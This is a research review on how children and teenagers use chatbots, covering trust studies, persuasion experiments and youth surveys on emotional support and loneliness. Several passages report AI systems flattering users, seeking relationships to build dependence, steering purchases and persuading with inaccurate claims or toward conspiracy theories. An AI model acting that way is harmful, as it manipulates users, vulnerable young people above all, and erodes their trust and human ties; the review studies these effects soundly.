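Young children will also turn to a chatbot rather than their parents for at least some kinds of question. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes a study that Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden published in September 2026. They tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a smartphone connected to a parent in a nearby room and an iPad running ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers had told ChatGPT the child's name and interests, and the child had chatted with it for about five minutes.

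Each child then heard 21 questions and chose who should answer each one. Only the chosen source replied, and muted microphones kept the other from hearing the child's choice. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word as a baby. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

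The researchers scored the choices from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for one who always chose ChatGPT. Converted into the average number of times out of seven that children chose ChatGPT, the results were:

| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Understanding other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

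Astor and colleagues predicted that children would favour ChatGPT on facts and their parents on personal matters, but made no prediction for questions about other people's behaviour. Children treated these questions much like questions about the moon, and the small difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Of the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but only one thought that their parent knew more than it did. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A six-year-old, asked whether it could make mistakes, said, "Yes, he just lied." That is anthropomorphism, because lying requires an intention to deceive, but we can't tell from one remark whether the child thought of ChatGPT as a person.

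The study measured which source children choose for information, not whom they are attached to. The researchers supplied the questions, and none of the children were upset. A boy who asks ChatGPT why people stare may still run to his father when he falls over. The preference for parents on personal questions doesn't establish attachment either, because a sensible child would expect a parent, but not ChatGPT, to know the child's first word.

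Astor and colleagues acknowledge that the children had more time to get used to ChatGPT than to the arrangement with their parents, and that novelty may have added to ChatGPT's appeal. They tested only one chatbot in one Swedish university city, tested the two age groups at different times, and did not ask the children to explain their choices. Children can also ask their parents questions at home every day, which is a reason to try the iPad while it is available.

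Astor and colleagues are concerned about how children learn to understand other people. A question about a classmate's silence has no single correct answer, but a parent who knows the classmate can say what is likely. If children often ask a chatbot instead, the researchers suggest, it may influence the concepts and language through which they learn this understanding. That could happen even if the child feels no affection for the chatbot.

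### When a chatbot tells a teenager that it cares

Kim and colleagues' experiment bears more closely on attachment. They recruited 284 American parents online, each with a child aged 11 to 15, and had parent and child read two short conversations. In both, a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot says that it cares and promises, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the "transparent" version, it points out that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through. Both versions encourage the student to speak to the group.

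Of the 253 young people who chose a version or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Another 27 did not want to chat with either. Parents, who chose for their child, were more cautious, but 53% of those with an opinion still picked the relational version and 29% the transparent one.

On five-point scales, the young people rated the relational chatbot higher on average than the transparent one for human-likeness (4.0 versus 3.3) and emotional closeness (3.6 versus 2.8). They also liked and trusted the relational chatbot more.

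None of these ratings measures whether a teenager believes that the chatbot is a person. The conversations labelled it as AI, and the human-likeness score averaged five ratings, including whether it seemed machine-like or human-like and how clearly it communicated. A teenager can rate it highly on all five while being certain that no human wrote the words. The closeness rating doesn't measure attachment either, because it came from one question about a chatbot that the teenager had read about but never talked to. The experiment does show that caring language makes young people feel closer to something they know is a machine, which is how a bond might begin even when a teenager doesn't mistake the chatbot for a person.

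Kim and colleagues suggest that a transparent chatbot can avoid some of this without being less helpful, because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky, and young people may well have found the transparent chatbot a little less helpful. Its average helpfulness rating was 3.88, compared with 4.29 for the relational chatbot. This gap of 0.41 was larger than the 0.31 gap in trust, which the adjusted analysis found significant.

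The transparent chatbot also sounded stiff and never spoke as "I", so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reminder that AI has no feelings. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such openness reduced trust and feelings of closeness even in young children. Companies therefore have some control over how close young users feel to a chatbot. According to Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI lets teenage users make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, but says it wants to avoid "blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship".

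Teenagers who preferred the caring chatbot had weaker family relationships and more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one. On the anxiety scale, where 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation, the first group scored 51.3 and the second 44.9. The first group was therefore close to average, and the unusual group was the 35 or so teenagers who preferred the transparent chatbot, who were calmer than most. Parents' ratings of depression showed no clear difference between the groups. The researchers warn that they can't tell whether unhappiness leads teenagers to prefer caring chatbots or whether using such chatbots makes them unhappier.

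The experiment also could not show that children are more susceptible than adults, because the paper analyses only the children's ratings, although their parents rated both chatbots too. Between the ages of 11 and 15, age made no difference to how human-like the chatbots seemed, and the younger participants trusted the relational chatbot only slightly more. Adults form such bonds too. Children of the Digital Age reports that half of the British adults who had interacted with an AI character told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that they felt emotionally connected to it. MIT's announcement of Turkle's book, quoted by Kitson, says that adults who use chatbots heavily "don't fare much better" than children.

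### Imaginary friends and digital pets

Children have always loved things that can't love them back. A girl may set a place at the table for an imaginary friend and know that nobody will eat the food. Teenagers cry when characters in novels die, and parents rarely worry that their children have confused fiction with reality. The studies by Xu and by Rosada and Krämer give some reason to be equally relaxed about chatbots, since the children in them did not simply mistake the machine for a human being.

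Turkle's own history of robotic toys offers some support for this view. She told Laine Perfas that Tamagotchis and Furbies, electronic pets of the 1990s, showed that "we love what we nurture". Rachel Feltman, who introduces the podcast by Kane and colleagues, tells a funny story about dropping her Tamagotchi into a glass of milk as a small child and watching it glitch until it died. Her story is only an anecdote, but it shows that a child can care about a gadget, lose it and be fine.

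A chatbot differs from a teddy bear because it answers. A child decides what a bear or an imaginary friend says, so any sympathy it offers comes from the child. A chatbot's replies come from a model that a company has trained. If a child asks whether the chatbot has feelings, it may say that it does and that it missed her. Someone else also writes the lines in a novel, but unlike a novel, a chatbot can address the child by name and continue the conversation indefinitely.

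The electronic pets are also an imperfect precedent because children had to look after them, which is why, by Turkle's account, children loved them. A companion chatbot offers to look after the child, which is much closer to what Bowlby meant by attachment.

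## Whether chatbots are more persuasive

A child who feels looked after by a chatbot might also be more inclined to do what it suggests. Harry's phrase "more persuasive, more intimate, and more powerful" includes both persuasiveness and intimacy. Researchers have tested chatbots' persuasiveness many times, mostly by having adults discuss politics with one for about ten minutes. The chatbots were very persuasive, but most of these conversations involved no intimacy.

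### What a conversation adds to a feed

If a recommender feed shows a girl ten videos praising a diet and she thinks, "I tried that and felt ill," the videos can't respond. A chatbot can answer that objection and the next one, and it can use whatever she has told it about herself. She may also have come to trust it over months of conversation. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a paper on using chatbots to intervene with people who post toxic comments, adds that people may be more open to influence from a chatbot because they don't fear its judgement.

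Persuasion by information relies on facts and arguments. Persuasion by personal fit tailors the case to the individual, such as by telling a nurse how a tax would affect hospitals. Persuasion by rapport relies on the listener liking or trusting the speaker. Harry's warning is mostly about this last kind.

Chatbots seem to be more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message by the same model. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so some of the gain may have come from the extra material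 rather than the back-and-forth.

### Chatbots against videos and skilled people

None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a social media feed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, came closest by comparing chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. In an experiment with 12,988 people, some watched a video arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the same policy with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, the campaign video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

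One short video represents a social media feed poorly, because a feed can show a teenager hundreds of videos along with her friends' reactions. How often people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is each time, so a chatbot could be more persuasive per minute and still change fewer minds than a feed.

Chatbots also beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 adults with either a chatbot or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, in points out of 100, compared with an unrelated chat.

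| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | Chatbots' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

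All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The researchers note that chatbots may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. For a child, these would include parents and friends.

### Facts

The chatbots' lead over the debaters came mainly from how much they could write. Debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than the coached debaters. Rapport may also have contributed a little, because people enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, but these ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of the arguments.

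In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use different strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories, did worse than the plain instruction. But when Chen and colleagues gave models the same factual instructions, they found no overall benefit, and GPT-4.1 became much less persuasive.

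In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. In 2025, instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

### Personal fit

The best-known evidence that chatbots persuade people by using personal information about them comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics.

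The odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. This means that when one was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). People easily misread this result. For example, in *Using AI?*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Allison Shapira wrote that personal information made GPT-4 "82% more persuasive than humans". In a simpler analysis by the researchers, the difference was 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

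The comparison with humans also can't show what the personal details added. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with them than without, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase.

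The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave a more precise estimate, finding that personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100 across three ways of tailoring arguments to the user. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* is more favourable to personalisation. It found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or values were effective in advertising, politics and health. Small average effects in politics may also be a poor guide to the effects of a companion chatbot, which might have six months of notes on a teenager's parents' divorce rather than just his age and city.

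### Rapport

Friendliness alone doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on the budget for a fictional flood barrier. Participants first read experts' advice, then talked to a chatbot that argued against it. The neutral, untailored chatbot was the most persuasive. Adding greetings, praise and emojis reduced its effect, and so did explaining things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. Doing both restored some of the effect but did not make the chatbot more persuasive than the neutral version. However, emojis are a superficial form of warmth, and participants did not have time to become attached to the chatbot.

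*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a companion. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with a relationship-seeking version scored 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness when conversations ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice.

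The topic made a bigger difference. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since a chat about a quarrel with your sister produces more advice to act on than a chat about taxes. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the relationship-seeking versions were better at changing people's minds on a disputed question.

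How often people talk to a chatbot may affect their view of it more than whether it remembers them. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user based on a questionnaire, and some had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

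People are less persuaded by a chatbot when they distrust its motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. ChatGPT was also worse at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people perceived it as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A child may be less suspicious of a companion chatbot she believes is on her side. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions could be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they know intimate details about their users, who are attached to them. This is plausible, but the persuasion experiments have not tested it.

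If chatbots persuade mainly through the facts they present, a homework assistant could be as persuasive as a make-believe girlfriend, and making companion chatbots less affectionate would not weaken their arguments. If they persuade mainly through rapport, the most attached children are the most at risk. Attachment could also matter by bringing users back every night, even if it makes no single argument more persuasive. The company then already has an audience, whereas political campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot at all. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

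### From an opinion to a habit

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can change people's actions, rather than their stated opinions. They had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

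Arguing with facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, where it produced a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act produced a gain of 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies produced 23.7. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If that carried over to personal decisions, a chatbot would have more influence on a boy who was already thinking of leaving school than on one who had never considered it.

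Chatbots can also influence what people choose to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it freely. When the products were labelled as sponsored and people were warned beforehand, 55.5% still chose one, a difference that could be due to chance. The finding is relevant to companion apps that earn money from advertising or in-app purchases.

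A single conversation's effect on opinions mostly wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Canvassers also competed with a chatbot to raise money for Save the Children. The chatbot persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than the canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

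A child who uses a companion chatbot has many conversations with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues say whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect has yet to be tested. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this from 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with a chatbot in each of four weeks. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), users of an exercise-coaching chatbot kept up their physical activity whether or not it was empathetic, but the empathetic version better maintained their intention to follow its suggestions.

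A chatbot may also change people's habits without arguing for anything. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for their next such conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a similar shift among people who received flattering advice over three weeks. These effects are closer to Harry's concern than a change of opinion on the minimum wage would be.

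### Persuasion that helps

Chatbots' persuasiveness can also help correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the work as evidence that information is an effective way to persuade. Conversation suits this task because believers often have particular evidence in mind, which a chatbot can address but a leaflet may miss. The same approach might help a teenager who has picked up a health myth from a video.

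In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. What a chatbot argues for depends on the people who build and instruct it and on its users, who can ask it to argue for almost anything.

### Adults in the experiments, children in the warning

All three studies led by Hackenburg included only adults, and none of the other persuasion experiments was designed to test children. One of the youngest groups was in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), where the 47 participants at the two-week follow-up averaged 22.6 years old. Kim and colleagues studied 11- to 15-year-olds, but did not test whether a chatbot could change their minds.

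Children could be easier to persuade than adults because they know less and have less practice in spotting weak arguments. Or they might be harder to persuade, for example if 300-word replies full of statistics bore them. Chatbots may also mislead children who feel no affection for them. The Swedish six- and eight-year-olds preferred to ask ChatGPT about facts, and if adults can't tell a chatbot's false claims from its true ones, an eight-year-old who trusts it more than her mother on facts is unlikely to do better.

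## How many young people turn to chatbots for support, and how they fare

The persuasion experiments tested adults, but researchers have also surveyed tens of thousands of children and teenagers about how they use chatbots. Most American teenagers use them, and a minority turn to them for emotional support. In multiple surveys, that minority was unhappier than their classmates. This fits Harry's warning, but the same pattern would appear if chatbots had no effect and unhappy children were more likely to turn to them.

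### Homework, company and advice

Far more children use chatbots than confide in them, but headlines often lump very different uses together. A girl may ask ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, chat with it for company when she is bored, or ask it what to do about her parents' fights.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 had used a chatbot, counting any kind of use. The share was 58% at ages 9 to 12, 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17, although most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a lower figure for 9- to 12-year-olds, nearly half, from another Common Sense survey.

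The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, according to the August 2026 report by JCOTS, the Virginia commission. Nearly a third used them every day, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

Fewer young people use chatbots for company. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Just over one in ten talked to AI for companionship. Their schools had all enrolled in the charity's programmes, so the students may not be typical.

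Popular Science's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026) repeats a much higher figure from a 2025 Common Sense survey, that 72% of American teenagers have interacted with AI companions. The survey excluded homework helpers but otherwise defined companions broadly. A presentation of it by Robb lists chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind" as one use. The 72% therefore includes teenagers who tried such a chat only once, and it is weak evidence of how many consider a chatbot a friend.

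Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, asked more directly whether children prefer chatbots to people, in a survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. He discussed the results with NPR in October 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). More than half already used chatbots. Roughly two to four children in every classroom (8–16% of a class of 25) said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child, though most still preferred a friend. Prinstein said children were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

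Estimates of how many young people seek emotional support from chatbots vary the most, and the studies behind them asked different questions. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest American survey of people aged 12 to 21, which asked about mental health advice. *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* (University of Ottawa) summarises an Ontario study that asked about help with feelings and relationships. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes an English survey that asked about mental health support in the past year.

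| Kind of use | Who answered | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use | US, ages 9–17 | March 2026 | 67% | Common Sense Media |
| Any chatbot use | US, ages 13–17 | Autumn 2025 | 64% | Pew, in JCOTS |
| Companionship | US, middle and high school | October 2025 – April 2026 | Over 10% | The Jed Foundation |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | US, ages 9–17 | March 2026 | About 32% | Common Sense Media |
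| Advice on relationships or problems | US, middle and high school | October 2025 – April 2026 | Nearly a third | The Jed Foundation |
| Help with feelings or relationships | Ontario, grades 4–12 | May 2025 – March 2026 | 21% | University of Ottawa |
| Mental health advice | US, ages 12–21 | November 2025 | 19% | McBain and colleagues |
| Mental health support | England, mostly ages 11–18 | February – May 2025 | 2.7% | Dolan |

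Common Sense reports that 86% of the children surveyed use AI and that 37% of those users have discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which works out to 32% of all the children surveyed.

Wording probably explains much of the spread. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether his best friend is angry with him is seeking relationship advice, but he may not consider it mental health support. The English students also answered earlier than the others, and chatbot use can change a lot in a year. Most of them attended schools in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and nearly 8,000 who began the survey stopped before the relevant questions. Dolan cites a 2026 review that found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and attributed the range to inconsistent definitions.

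Nearly three in five students in the Jed Foundation's survey had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but not necessarily for support. A stressed student may just want help finishing an essay. NPR's October report on the same research gave a figure of nearly two-thirds, which combined use for companionship with use under stress. Readers could easily take this to mean most American children have an AI companion.

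Young people who have sought advice from a chatbot also don't necessarily rely on it. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 42.8% of those who asked chatbots for mental health advice did so at least monthly, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). That is about 8% of everyone surveyed. Nationally, that share would still be several million young people, enough to include many who are seriously unwell.

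### The Ontario study

The largest of these studies found that students who sought emotional support from AI were about twice as likely as other students to have serious emotional difficulties. Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and three colleagues analysed anonymous questionnaires from 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) in four Ontario school boards and published the results in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2026.

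The University of Ottawa reports that 8,408 of them, about 21%, had turned to AI for emotional support or for advice about friends, family or other relationships. Among these students, 57.7% had clinical-level emotional difficulties, compared with 29.2% of the rest. They were also lonelier and felt they mattered less to other people.

"Clinical level" means that a student's answers passed a cut-off on a standard questionnaire, the Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales, not that a doctor had diagnosed them. About 35% of all the students passed it, so the cut-off picks out a large group rather than a few severe cases.

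Based on the published figures, about 35% of students with clinical-level difficulties had sought emotional support from AI, compared with about 14% of students without them.

Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that girls, gender-diverse students and students who were not white were more likely to seek emotional support from AI. The link between seeking this support and emotional difficulties was weaker among gender-diverse students than among boys, and it did not differ significantly between school levels. Students who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems.

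Bonnesen and her colleagues then adjusted for demographics, loneliness, feelings of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork. In effect, they compared students who confided in AI with equally lonely students who did not. The gap shrank from 98% to 26%, so if 40% of a group of non-users had clinical-level difficulties, about 50% of otherwise similar users would.

This doesn't mean that chatbots raise the risk by 26%. One questionnaire can't show whether the difficulties came before or after the chatbot use, and a student's earlier depression or a divorce at home could account for the remaining gap. The adjustment could also hide part of the harm by comparing only equally lonely students, since confiding in a chatbot might make a student lonelier and the loneliness might then make her depressed. Bonnesen said the findings don't mean that AI causes these struggles, and suggested that seeking support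 from a chatbot might be a sign that a young person needs more human connection.

### What a selection effect looks like

A selection effect is a difference between users and non-users that existed before the use began. Imagine a school with 1,000 students, 100 of whom are distressed. Suppose 40% of the distressed students and 20% of the others ask a chatbot for support, and the chatbot has no effect on any of them.

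| | Ask a chatbot | Don't ask | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not distressed | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |
| Share distressed | 18% | 8% | 10% |

Distress is more than twice as common among users, even though the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot instead helps 10 of the 40 distressed users recover, 30 of the 220 users are still distressed. That is about 14%, still well above the 8% among non-users. A survey taken at that point would make the chatbot look harmful even though it had helped.

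In Ontario, students with difficulties were about two and a half times as likely as the others to have sought AI support, only slightly more than the twofold difference in the invented school. Distress alone could plausibly produce much of the Ontario difference, because distressed people tend to seek support, which is also why psychotherapists' patients are unhappier than average.

The same problem affects the American results. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. But its definition of AI included search summaries and image generators, which few people use for companionship. Teenagers also use AI more than younger children do, so if teenagers are lonelier, age could explain part of the gap.

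In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI for companionship or emotional support had poorer mental health and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to it.

Comparing chatbot users with one another does not settle the matter either. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. Yutong Zhang, who led the work at Stanford University, compared AI companionship to a snack that briefly relieves loneliness but doesn't nourish. That may be right, but people often have more to confide when more is wrong in their lives,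 so low wellbeing may have led them to confide in AI companions rather than resulted from it.

Chatbots may also harm young people who were already struggling when they started using them, which could lead them to use chatbots more. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. To separate these effects, researchers can follow the same children over time and check whether chatbot use predicts a later change in mood, or randomly assign people to use a chatbot differently or stop using one.

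### Trials with adults

Random assignment solves the selection problem because unhappy people are no more likely to be put in one group than another. In a four-week trial published in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice modes, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

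The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence at the end, whichever version they used. This is weaker evidence because participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness could have led some of them to chat for longer. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

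In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that a conversation with a companion chatbot at least briefly reduced adults' loneliness, about as much as talking to a person did and more than watching YouTube videos did. People who used a chatbot daily for a week continued to feel less lonely after their sessions. Feeling heard appeared to be an important reason.

In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The participants were general users, not schoolchildren. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

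The evidence is not overwhelming. If giving up AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference in loneliness at least this large about 3% of the time. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and those who expected to benefit may have reported that they did. Expectations less easily explain the increase in meetings with other people, although that result presumably also depends on what participants reported.

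Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a friend, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Without ChatGPT, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A student who can't ask a chatbot to explain fractions may likewise have to call a classmate, and the two may go on to talk about other things.

That mechanism doesn't require attachment, which is a problem for Harry's account. An impersonal homework assistant could make a child lonelier by removing reasons to talk to people, and making companion chatbots less affectionate wouldn't prevent that. The mechanism also reconciles Zhao's result with De Freitas's, because a conversation with a chatbot can cheer someone up that day while regular use reduces the time they spend with people over the month.

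Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots, also on adults, and found some direct evidence of dependence. The effects were modest on average, but a few people could still have been badly affected.

### What researchers know about minors

JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that scientific evidence on minors' engagement with chatbots is limited. It found growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional and relational harm, but little that could establish, across the population, that particular design features cause the harm. The technology is new, and its effects are hard to separate from those of family, temperament and circumstances. JCOTS also noted documented harms to adults as well as children.

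Researchers who suspect that companion chatbots harm lonely twelve-year-olds would find it hard to justify ethically a trial that gives one to a random half of them. Zhao's design would be easier to defend, because it asks people who already use AI to stop for a while. A version with teenagers could measure loneliness, time with friends and distress at losing the chatbot. Measuring that distress would test attachment more directly than most surveys do.

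Surveys so far offer only hints of emotional dependence. Common Sense Media found that 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, would find it hard to go without for a month. But a child who relies on AI to start an essay, with no emotional dependence on it, would answer the same way. A better hint comes from the children who discuss feelings or personal problems with AI. A quarter of them, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, sometimes feel that it understands them better than most people do. Harry's description of something that "claims to understand" fits their experience well.

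The AI Psychological Research Coalition wants to fill these gaps. Prinstein helped convene its first conference, held at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026. SmarterArticles reports that organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. One partner was the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the superintelligence statement that Harry signed. Dalia Hashad, the institute's chief state affairs officer, told the meeting that "we are in a public health emergency."

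The surveys show that many unhappy children are consulting chatbots, whose effects on children hardly anyone has tested. That is a good reason to test them quickly, but the surveys don't establish that chatbots have caused an emergency. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) presents the coalition's agenda as a response to "AI's psychological harms". Research that starts from harms could easily neglect the children whom chatbots help, and there may be many of them.

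### The case for chatbots

Most young people who ask chatbots for help say they get it. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who sought mental health advice from chatbots rated it somewhat or very helpful. The English students were less positive, perhaps because they could choose a neutral answer, but 55.9% found the support helpful and 12.8% unhelpful. These ratings don't prove that anyone's mental health improved. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that people can rate advice more highly because it flatters them.

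A chatbot's most obvious advantage is its availability. The Popular Science article opens with an invented but realistic girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend. She doesn't want to wake her parents, so she types to a chatbot, and twenty minutes later she is calm enough to sleep. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?", a question a parent might have tired of. A few such conversations seem unlikely to do much harm, and a night's sleep is a real benefit.

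Privacy is another advantage. A boy who thinks he may be gay, or a girl who is ashamed of how she eats, may be able to type what they could not say aloud. Secondary school students in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists* valued the idea of an AI counsellor that was always available and didn't judge them, but they also worried that it might say the wrong thing and make matters worse.

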